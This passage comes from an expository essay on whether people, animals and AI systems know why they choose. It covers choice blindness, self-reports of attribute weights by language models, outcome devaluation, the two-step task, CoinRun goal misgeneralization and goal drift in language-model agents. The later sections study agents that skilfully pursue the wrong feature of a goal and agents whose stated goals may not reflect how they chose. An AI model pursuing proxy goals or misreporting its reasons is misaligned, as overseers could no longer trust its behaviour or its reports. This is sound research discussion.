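*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people missed 87% of these swaps at the time and still hadn't noticed 70% by the end of the experiment. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that the reasons people gave for swapped and real choices didn't differ significantly in qualities such as certainty and specificity. Later experiments replicated the effect with consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

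But people can notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer. In 8 of 30 trials, it showed them the photograph they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants mentioned 56% of these swaps at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet showing all 30. They identified 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked about 3% of the others. The ten people who had never mentioned a swap identified the pairs as well as the rest did. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

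Pupils widen when people are surprised, and they were wider after swaps than after unaltered choices, even when people didn't mention the swap. For swaps that people neither mentioned nor identified later, there were only 16 usable trials, too few to show whether the pupils had reacted.

This shows that silence is poor evidence of not noticing. Eight of the ten people who never mentioned a swap said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. People can therefore give reasons for a choice they know they didn't make, so a fluent explanation is also poor evidence of what guided a choice. This doesn't prove that people in the original experiment noticed the card trick, because someone holding a photograph has good reason to think it is the one she pointed to, while a computer can obviously show the wrong picture.

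### How to compare reports with choices

Choice blindness experiments test whether people remember which option they chose. To test whether people know how much each attribute counted, researchers estimate the weights from many choices each person makes, ask the person to report the weights, and compare the two sets.

Suppose the renter's choices give weights of 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for light, but she reports 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Researchers usually measure the match by the correlation between the fitted weights wᵢ and the reported weights vᵢ:

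r = Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)(vᵢ − v̄) / √[Σᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)² × Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²]

Here w̄ and v̄ are the averages of the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the reported weights, plotted against the fitted ones, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The renter's correlation is 0.76. It would have been 1 if she had reported 50, 30 and 20, because the correlation does not depend on the scale she uses.

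Someone who chooses by rent alone has weights of 1, 0 and 0. If she says that only rent mattered, her reported weights correlate perfectly with the weights behind her choices. A sample with many such people can therefore overstate how well people who balance several attributes know their own weights.

The comparison also depends on fitting the right model. According to *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum. Under that assumption, an accurate report of using a shortcut could look like a mistake.

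### What people know about their weights

Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 watched someone else choose. In two of the studies, people chose between imaginary homes to rent that differed in attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. Each person made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes, and had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that anyone would ask about it.

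The researchers fitted six models to each person's choices. One was the full weighted sum, and the others used one or more of three shortcuts. The shortcuts were choosing by a single attribute, giving the same weight to every attribute considered, and noting which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. In simulations, the fitting procedure identified the right shortcuts for at least 80% of artificial choosers.

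The full weighted sum best described only 40% of participants. That figure excludes anyone who combined considerations in another way, such as by counting how many attributes favoured each home.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
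| Using only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Participants who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the two studies of homes used a single attribute, and most of them could name it. These participants raised the averages only slightly. People could also do well by knowing which attributes they had ignored, but the correlations remained substantial when Morris and colleagues counted only the three attributes with the most weight. In the study of films, only 15% used a single attribute, and people reported their weights less accurately.

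People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. More than half got some part of the description wrong, although people still did much better than chance, since guessing would have produced a fully correct description about one time in six. Some of these apparent errors may come from the fitted models, which assumed that nobody changed method during the 100 choices. The errors still matter because the reported weights are compatible with several processes, and only the description of the method covers which one a person used.

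Specialists did not expect people to report their weights so accurately. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80. The group also predicted, on average, that 36% of people would describe their own method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tried many measures to explain these differences, including questionnaires about how much insight people think they have into themselves, but none reliably predicted accuracy.

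### Whether choosers know more than observers

If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people explain their choices with shared theories, a well-informed observer should explain those choices as accurately as the person who made them. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each observer with an earlier participant, the chooser. The observer saw all 100 pairs of options, pressed the button the chooser had pressed for each, and then estimated the chooser's weights and method. Only observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

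Choosers still did better than observers. For choices between homes, the observers' average correlation was about 0.63, which was 0.17 lower than the choosers'. For choices between films, it was about 0.32, which was 0.25 lower. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to describe the whole method correctly.

So choosers must have had some information that observers lacked. Morris and colleagues think it plausibly came from introspection, meaning direct awareness of how they were choosing. But the choosers also already knew their own tastes. A woman who has always hated traffic noise can report that it counts heavily for her without noticing anything about how she made these 100 choices.

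Two results count somewhat against this alternative. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers similar to the chooser in age and background did no better than other observers. The researchers accept that neither result rules it out, because a person may know her tastes without much experience, and strangers of the same age may not share them.

The conditions also favoured self-knowledge, because each choice came with a table of attributes. Someone viewing a real flat has to notice for herself that it is dark. Nisbett and Wilson had expected people to report accurately when an influence is noticeable and plausible, as every attribute in the table was. Their stockings study therefore doesn't conflict with high correlations in choices like these. Nisbett and Wilson would have trouble explaining the choosers' advantage over observers, however.

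Morris and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to change how people choose in a way they couldn't have predicted and see whether their reports change to match.

### Language models trained on random weights

Researchers can run this kind of test on a language model because they can train new preferences into it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did so with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability* (2025).

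The researchers invented 100 characters and gave each one a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained each model on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in total. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights.

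The trained models then made new choices for the same characters, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. The estimated weights correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without letting them state a decision or see their earlier decisions.

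The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the models answered the same questions without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. So the trained models weren't just reporting what most buyers want, and they couldn't have inferred their weights by looking back at their choices.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

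A third experiment tested whether this training helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. The models used their existing beliefs about 100 new characters to choose for them, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the experiment with random weights, because common sense could guide both the choice and the report. Part of the improvement might come from learning to express common-sense preferences as numbers.

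Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model on choices may also have trained it to report the matching weights. For example, the model might have stored something equivalent to "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" and used it both to choose and to answer. Its report would then be accurate even though it hadn't observed its own decision, just as a person can know her tastes without having watched herself choose.

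### Naming the attribute that decided a choice

A language model can report its general weights accurately and still misidentify what mattered most in a particular choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software, and then name the attribute that had mattered most. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was ever better on all four.

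For each model and topic, they fitted a logistic model to choices from 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones. It has the same form as the softmax rule for two options:

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute i, βᵢ is that attribute's weight, and β₀ allows for a bias towards the option labelled A. The fitted "driver" of the choice is the attribute whose βᵢdᵢ most favours the predicted option. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1 and safety 0.8. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1 towards A and safety contributes 1.6 towards B. All else being equal, the logistic model predicts B, and the driver is safety, although efficacy has the larger weight.

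Across four language models, each tested with and without thinking, the logistic models predicted 80.4% of the new choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that gave all attributes equal weight. But the attribute that a language model named as driving its choices matched the one the logistic model identified only 61.0% of the time.

The second figure somewhat understates how good the reports were. When the logistic model predicted the wrong option, its driver was an attribute favouring the option that the language model had rejected, so a sensible reason for the language model's actual choice couldn't match it. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices was 61.0/80.4, or about 76%.

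Some of the remaining mismatches are near ties, in which two attributes contributed almost equally. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option actually chosen, the named attribute differed from the driver 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

In two control versions, Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label. The models named these irrelevant attributes in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

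### Thinking and non-thinking settings

In the thinking settings, the language models reasoned before they answered. Averaging the published results over drugs, policies and software gives these figures:

| Model | Choices predicted, without thinking | Choices predicted, with thinking | Named attribute matched driver, without thinking | Named attribute matched driver, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
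| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

Thinking made the first three models' choices slightly harder to predict, but their reports more often matched what drove those choices. Ministral's reports got worse with thinking. Its thinking setting used a separately trained version of the model. The logistic models predicted only 65% of that version's choices, so they were a poor guide to what drove those choices.

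The other three may have improved because they weighed the attributes in their reasoning and drew on that reasoning in their reports. But written reasoning could also help a model find a better explanation for an option it already favoured. Separate experiments are needed to test whether reasoning models settle on an answer before they write their reasons.

The models' reports could also have been after-the-fact explanations. Each model wrote its choice first and the attribute second, so it could pick an attribute that fitted the option it had just named. Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a new conversation, to score how decisive each difference was without making a choice. The attribute that contributed most by these scores matched the driver 61.3% of the time, almost as often as the directly reported attribute did. Having just made the choice therefore gave the models no overall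 advantage in naming its driver. This comparison differs somewhat from the one between choosers and observers, because the same model did both tasks.

### Removing the attribute

When the named attribute and the fitted driver differ, the report might be right and the logistic model wrong. Freedman and Toni tested this in three settings where language models answered without thinking. For the 314 cases in which the two disagreed, they hid one attribute at a time to see whether the choice changed.

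Hiding the fitted driver changed the choice in 59% of these cases, compared with 36% for hiding the named attribute. Setting each one to medium for both options, instead of hiding it, changed the choice in 60% and 31% of cases, respectively. So when the fitted driver and the named attribute differed, the choice usually depended more on the fitted driver.

Some of the choices would probably have changed anyway. Across the wider experiment, repeated runs of the same problem, some with the attributes or options reordered, produced the same choice only 73% of the time. The 36% therefore doesn't show that the named attributes mattered in that many cases. But this instability should have affected both figures, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

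Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief". They take the idea from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that whether a system believes something depends on stable patterns in its behaviour, not on its internal structure. In their view, the models act as if they had priorities among the attributes, but can only partly report them. They make this claim only for simple choices of this kind. They did not examine the models' internals, so the claim is only that the models behave as if they weigh the attributes. The experiments that hid attributes show that the choices depended on those attributes, but not how the models combined them.

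### Why the figures can't be ranked

Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models' correlations of about 0.75 with the human figure of roughly 0.80 and suggest that language models can report their weights about as accurately as people. The two correlations measure different things. The human figure averages one correlation per person, each calculated over nine attributes. The models' figure is a single correlation over 500 attributes from 100 kinds of decision.

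The correlation between reported weights and the weights implied by choices can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated within each decision or across decisions. Suppose a model's choices imply weights of 80 and 60 for the size and light of a condo, but it reports 60 and 80. For refrigerators, its choices imply −80 and −60 for noise and energy use, but it reports −60 and −80. Within each decision, the correlation is −1 because the reports reverse the order of the two weights. Across all four attributes, it is 0.96 because the reported weights have the correct signs.

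The tasks differ as well. About half the people choosing homes had to name only one attribute, whereas the language models had to report five random weights they had learned from examples. The people also reported their own tastes, while the models answered for a fictional character.

Freedman and Toni's 61.0% concerns single choices, where the right answer can differ from the attribute with the largest weight. It isn't a correlation, so it can't show that their models knew less about themselves than GPT-4o did. The renter gives most weight to rent, which favours flat A. If she takes flat B, her main reason is the shorter commute, so someone who said "rent" would be wrong about this choice despite being right about her general weights.

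The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% also doesn't measure how much better the models chose than explained. Guessing between two options is right half the time, but there were four attributes to name. If a model picked at random among only the attributes favouring its choice, its chance of being right would depend on how many there were.

### Accurate reports without explicit weighing

Even a perfect report of the weights wouldn't show that someone had weighed anything explicitly, because the fitted weights only summarise her choices. A renter who bases each decision on one attribute, drawn at random, might know how often she uses each one. If she reported those frequencies, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as her weights, they would match the fitted weights exactly, although she had never weighed one attribute against another.

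The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained answered each choice with a single letter, "A" or "B", and wrote no reasoning first. They combined the attributes without explicit weighing, but when asked about their weights, they gave reports that matched the learned weights fairly well.

An inaccurate report doesn't show that explicit weighing was absent either. The people choosing homes and films reported their weights only after 100 choices. Someone could have weighed each choice carefully, changed how much traffic mattered to her halfway through, and been unable to summarize her choices in nine numbers.

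## Habit tests that change an outcome's value after learning

A commuter turns left at the same junction every morning. She may turn because she wants to get to the office, or the sight of the junction may trigger the turn. She can truthfully say that the left turn leads to the office, but that doesn't settle why she makes it. If she sets out for the shops on her day off and turns left anyway, the turn no longer depends on where she wants to go.

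Psychologists teach an animal or a person an action that earns a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the action continues. This method, called outcome devaluation, separates what an action earned in the past from what it would earn now.

### Spoiling a rat's reward

Adams and Dickinson reported the first such test in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and also gave them a second food that came without pressing. They then paired the pellets with illness for some rats, so that those rats no longer wanted them, and paired the second food with illness for the others. When the rats could press again, those that no longer wanted the pellets pressed less. Feeling ill can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

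During the test, the lever delivered no pellets, so the rat could use only what it already knew. If the lever had delivered pellets, the rat would have learned from each press that pressing now led to something disgusting, and almost any learner would soon have stopped.

A model-free learner stores a single number, Q, for how well pressing has paid. After each press, it moves Q part of the way towards the reward r that it has just received:

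Q := Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far Q moves after each press. If Q starts at 0, α is 0.2 and each pellet is worth 1, Q rises to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49 over the first three presses and reaches 0.89 after ten.

A model-based learner stores what pressing leads to, and works out the value when it has to choose:

V(press) = Σₒ P(o | press) u(o)

Here P(o | press) is the chance that pressing produces outcome o, and u(o) is what that outcome is worth to the rat now. If every press produces a pellet, V is 1 before the illness and 0 after it.

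| | Model-free value of pressing | Model-based value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| After ten rewarded presses | 0.89 | 1 |
| After illness paired with the pellets | 0.89 | 0 |
| After illness paired with the other food | 0.89 | 1 |

The model-free value stays at 0.89 because the rat came to dislike the pellets without pressing the lever. If the best alternative, such as grooming, is worth 0.3, the model-free rat presses the lever again, while the model-based rat grooms.

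The model-free rat will eventually stop pressing, because each press in the test earns nothing. With r at 0, Q falls to 0.29 after five presses. Q would fall just as fast if the pellets had not been devalued, so experimenters compare responses for a devalued reward with responses for one that has kept its value.

Rats resemble the model-based learner after moderate training and the model-free learner after extensive training. Dickinson and his colleagues first showed that extensively trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). Damage to different parts of a rodent's brain can impair one kind of control and spare the other, which suggests that rats have both and that repetition shifts the balance between them.

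Dickinson calls an action goal-directed if it depends on a representation of what the action causes and a representation of what that outcome is currently worth. The lecture notes *Instrumental Actions* roughly equate these with the belief and the desire in philosophers' desire-belief model. A habit depends on neither representation, since its strength comes from what the action earned before. The notes still count a habit as directed at an outcome, since the animal acts because the action used to produce that outcome. In this sense, a rat can press a lever in order to get food even when it doesn't want any.

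### Whether repetition makes people's actions habitual

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) reported that extensive training has the same effect on people. Their 31 participants learned to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain patterns on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. When tested again, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group largely kept pressing.

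Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by overtraining, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The students who had practised 33 times were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist than those who had practised twice.

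Two of the five experiments closely followed Tricomi's. In one of them, the one-day group pressed about 2,100 times on average during training and the three-day group about 11,400 times. Both groups pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, by 1.1 presses per second in the one-day group and 1.65 in the three-day group. The three-day group also agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". Their pressing may have become more automatic without becoming less sensitive to the snack's value, although the groups' overall scores for automaticity didn't differ reliably.

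These failures don't show that people lack habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, far longer than the training in any of their experiments. They also describe a field experiment in which people who said they habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Rats also stay goal-directed after long training if they can choose between two responses, and people had such a choice in three of the five experiments.

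Two larger studies, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also failed to reproduce Tricomi's effect. Both found that most participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after one day of training. The researchers concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that further training adds nothing.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest that many of these people still wanted the snack. A person who is full may press to get food for later, or because she thinks she is supposed to collect more. In either case her pressing is goal-directed, and the experimenter is wrong to assume that the reward has lost its value.

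To make the change in value harder to misunderstand, they paid 107 students in diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, then announced that gold would reduce their earnings. Again, three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one, though the data favoured no effect by only about 1.6 to 1. Of the 107 participants, 71 clearly changed what they did, and most of the others changed somewhat. Clear changes were more common after three days of training (77%) than after one (56%). Participants who still rated gold as fairly pleasant were less likely to cut back. The correlation was modest, at 0.32, and weaker still when the researchers reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's studies.

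Misunderstanding probably can't explain every case. Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, had people swipe left or right to earn silver and gold coins, then made one kind of coin worthless. Before the test, participants could take whichever coins they liked, and the researchers excluded the few who didn't prefer the valuable ones. Even so, 53 of 108 healthy participants showed little or no preference for the swipe that earned the valuable coin. Using activity during training in the left posterior putamen, a region researchers associate with habits, the team could predict whether a participant would be in this group about 63% of the time, compared with about half the time by guessing.

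But participants who could say which swipe earned which coin were more likely to adapt, so some of the others may just not have known. Suppose silver is worth 1, gold is now worth 0, and a woman has no idea which swipe earns which. Each swipe is then worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

She will swipe both ways equally often, as she would from habit, even if she works out the consequences as well as her knowledge allows.

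The same ambiguity affects research on obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients are more likely than healthy people to keep responding for outcomes that have become worthless, which looks like excessive habit. De Wit and colleagues point to an earlier study in which this persistence was associated with poor knowledge of what each response earned. They interpret that finding, and their own failure to induce habits in healthy people, as signs that these patients have weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

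### The two-step task

Devaluation usually gives researchers one test per person. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a task that separates model-free from model-based choice on every trial. A person first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one, but 30% of the time each leads to the other screen. She then chooses between two options on the screen she reaches and sometimes wins a reward. The chances of winning drift slowly, so she has to keep learning.

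The informative trials are the ones she wins after an unusual transition. Suppose she values everything at 0.5 and α is 0.2. She chooses left, lands on yellow, picks an option there and wins 1. The value of that option rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A simple model-free learner also credits the first choice with the win, so the value of left also rises to 0.6, while the value of right stays at 0.5.

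A model-based learner values each first choice a by the screens s that it may lead to and the best option b on each:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) max_b Q(s, b)

This gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 for left and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57 for right. Right has the higher value because it leads more often to yellow, where the win happened.

| | Left | Right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.600 | 0.500 | Left |
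| Model-based | 0.530 | 0.570 | Right |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.565 | 0.535 | Left |

Model-free learners therefore tend to repeat a rewarded first choice whatever the transition, while model-based learners repeat it mainly after a common one, as *Active inference and the two-step task* explains. Daw and colleagues found that people did some of both. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, and more so after a common transition. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* cites 19 studies of people, including Daw's, as evidence that a mixture explains choices better than either kind of learning alone.

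A mixture that fits well doesn't prove that two systems are at work. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) simulated people who plan with a mistaken model of the task. For example, someone might suspect that one of the first two options lowers her chance of winning later. If she wins after choosing it, she becomes less suspicious and picks it again, which looks model-free. Real participants' choices became almost entirely model-based when Feher da Silva and Hare gave them fuller instructions, with a story that explained the transitions.

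Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan (2015) showed that a model-free learner can also be mistaken for a model-based one if it remembers more about the last trial. It could learn separate habits such as "after a win on yellow, choose right" and "after a loss on yellow, choose left". These habits reproduce much of the model-based pattern without using a model of where left and right lead. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises the possibility that people who seem model-free are instead repeating whole sequences of actions that have worked before.

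The model-free part of people's choices may not reflect habit in any case. According to de Wit and colleagues, three studies compared the same people on both kinds of test. Those whose choices were more model-based on the two-step task also adapted better to devaluation, but their model-free scores told the researchers nothing about it. Kevin Miller and colleagues (2019) offer a possible reason, in work that *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) cites against equating habits with model-free learning. On their account, repetition alone strengthens a habit:

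H := H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 when the animal performs the action and 0 when it doesn't, and reward does not appear. A model-free value depends on how good the action's results were, but if Miller and colleagues are right, a habit's strength depends only on how often the animal has performed the action. A commuter could therefore have a strong habit of taking a turn that had never been a good one.

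### Rats that pause at a junction

Rats in a familiar maze sometimes stop where the path divides and look one way and then the other. Psychologists in the 1930s, among them Edward Tolman, called this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to be trying out the paths in its head. Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) recorded from cells in the hippocampus, each of which normally fires when the rat is at a particular place. While a rat paused at the choice point, the cells for places ahead fired in sequence, first along one path and then along the other. Redish's laboratory later found cells in another brain region, the ventral striatum, that fire both when a rat gets a reward and when it is at a choice point.

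This comes closer to deliberation than anything in a record of choices, because the rat's brain represents at least two options, and perhaps their values, before the rat moves. Redish (2016) describes how the pauses and forward sequences become rarer as a rat repeats the same route and its path becomes more regular. This pattern fits the shift from goal-directed action to habit, observed here as a change in what happens before the choice.

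The recordings don't show that the sequences determine which way the rat turns. Its brain could replay both paths while something else determines the turn. An experimenter could rule this out only by disrupting the sequences and seeing whether the rat's choices change. If the sequences do guide the turn, rats deliberate in the broad sense of comparing options before they act, without conscious lists or words.

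### Networks whose training and behaviour differ

Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) showed that a network trained by a model-free method doesn't have to act out of habit. They used such a method, which adjusted the weights slowly, to train a recurrent network on many rounds of the two-step task. A recurrent network carries some of its internal activity forward from one step to the next. They then froze the weights and let the network play new rounds. After a win that followed an unusual transition, the network tended to switch its first choice, as a model-based learner would.

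With frozen weights, the network could adapt only through its activity, which carried information about its recent choices and rewards. Training had in effect produced a second, faster way of learning within the network. Akam's objection applies here too, because rules such as "after a win on yellow, choose right" could produce the same choices. Later researchers made the task harder to solve with such rules. For example, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version in which left and right sometimes swap their usual destinations, and a signal announces each swap. A learner with only the original rule would then choose wrongly, though it could learn another rule for the signal.

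Devaluation is awkward to apply to a trained network. An experimenter can make food less valuable to a rat, but most networks receive no reward once training ends, so setting the reward to zero then changes nothing. A fixed policy will also usually fail Kenton and colleagues' requirement that an agent adapt when its actions have new effects. Researchers can instead change the situation they present to the network.

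The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right.

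The agent's score alone would have been a misleading measure of how often it went after the coin. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. The baseline for an agent that ignores the coin was 55.50%, because such an agent often bumps into it on the way. The small difference could come from better jumping.

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game that resembles outcome devaluation more closely. Agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. The agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward.

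An agent that keeps doing the same thing after an outcome's value changes may be acting from habit, or it may be pursuing something other than what the experimenter had in mind. The key-collecting agent found its way to keys in mazes it had never seen, so it wasn't repeating a fixed movement, and it may have been pursuing keys for their own sake. The participants who kept pressing for a snack may have wanted to save it for later.

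These agents were small networks trained on a single game, and modest changes in training corrected the fault. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made Langosco's agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere. The experiments show that a policy can be skilful and well rewarded while its behaviour depends on the wrong feature of the outcome, but they do not measure what current systems can do.

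### Changing the goals of language-model agents

Experimenters can change a language model's goal by instructing it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents managed simulated share portfolios with goals such as maximising profit or minimising emissions, and in some runs the researchers switched the agent from one goal to another. At the end of each run, they asked the agent what its goal was. When switching was the only pressure, agents whose stated goals had drifted almost always described a mix of the two goals, such as a balanced portfolio of profitable and low-emission shares. Only GPT-4o mini ever stated the competing goal outright.

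The agent wrote the hybrid goal after choosing its shares, so the goal may not describe how it chose them, even though it sounds like the product of weighing. A researcher would have to check whether the purchases traded profit against emissions at a steady rate, or whether old purchases remained in the portfolio after the switch.

An agent may also fail to reach a changed goal because the new task is too hard for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) controls for this by rearranging the grid an agent has to cross without changing the difficulty. If the agent does worse after such a change, lack of ability is a less likely explanation. The study also gives the agent several goals at once and uses probes to test whether its internal activity contains information about the goal before and after it reasons. These measurements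 could help distinguish an agent that has lost track of a goal from one that represents the goal but does not act on it.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, have designed a full devaluation experiment for a language-model agent, though they haven't run it. It would go as follows:

1. Train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, one briefly and the other at length.
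2. Devalue one outcome. The experimenter can announce to the agent that this outcome has lost its value, or can run a separate phase in which it silently stops earning any reward.
3. Test both copies without feedback.
4. Ask which response earns which outcome, to find out whether an agent that carries on lacks that knowledge.
5. Where the network's parts can be told apart, silence the pathway from cue to response and see whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome again.

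The last step could show whether strong habits or weak goal-directed control causes the insensitivity, which behaviour in the devaluation test alone can't show. If strong habits are the cause, the insensitivity should appear only after long training, the agent should still know what each response earns, and silencing the pathway should restore its flexibility. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, the length of training should make little difference, the agent should know little about what each response earns, and silencing the pathway should not help.

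Unlike rats, language models have been trained on text about habits and devaluation, so a model might act like an overtrained rat because that text describes one. Schulz and Scheuber propose to check this with a third copy that is given a description of the training but doesn't go through it. If that copy behaves in the same way, the experiment can't show that the training had any effect beyond what a description would produce. Silencing a pathway inside the network partly avoids this problem, because the input stays the same and any change in behaviour must come from the silencing.

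### Responsiveness to consequences

An agent that stops working for a reward once it has been spoiled is responding to the consequences of its actions. This is evidence against a fixed habit, but only weak evidence that the agent explicitly weighs considerations, since rats also pass this test after moderate training. Some people who pass it also report acting without thinking.

Passing these tests doesn't require the agent to weigh one consideration against another. A rat that cares only about food can work out that a lever no longer gives it anything it wants, and stop pressing it. Nagel's man, conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink, would also pass if the experimenter let him drink his fill first, because he would no longer want a drink. To reveal his conditioning, the experimenter would have to change what the action leads to, for example by putting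 a working drinks machine next to the sharpener.

Failing such a test does not show that the rat never weighed benefit against effort. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 and the effort of each press subtracts 0.3. A model-free learner's Q-value for pressing will settle near 0.7, which already combines the two. The rat made the trade-off gradually during learning and now acts on the result without weighing them again.

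To test for weighing at the moment of choice, an experimenter would need to offer options with more than one kind of outcome and gradually change the value of one outcome. A rat might choose between a lever that gives a little food with some water and another that gives more food but no water. As the rat gets thirstier, it should switch to the first lever. The more food the second lever gives, the thirstier the rat should have to be before it switches. If a rat had never faced these combinations and still switched at the right points on its first test, without feedback, it would be combining what it knew about food and water as it chose.

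## How people and networks perform when deliberation is cut short

Researchers can also test how much a choice depends on deliberation in the moment by leaving little time for it. If someone chooses nearly as well in a hurry, either the choice never needed deliberation or earlier practice had made it unnecessary.

### Fireground commanders

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and looked for decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. They asked what the options were, how the officer had picked one and how long the choice took.

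The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had dealt with, so the researchers also counted it separately.

| How the officer decided | Pumping station | Other incidents | Total |
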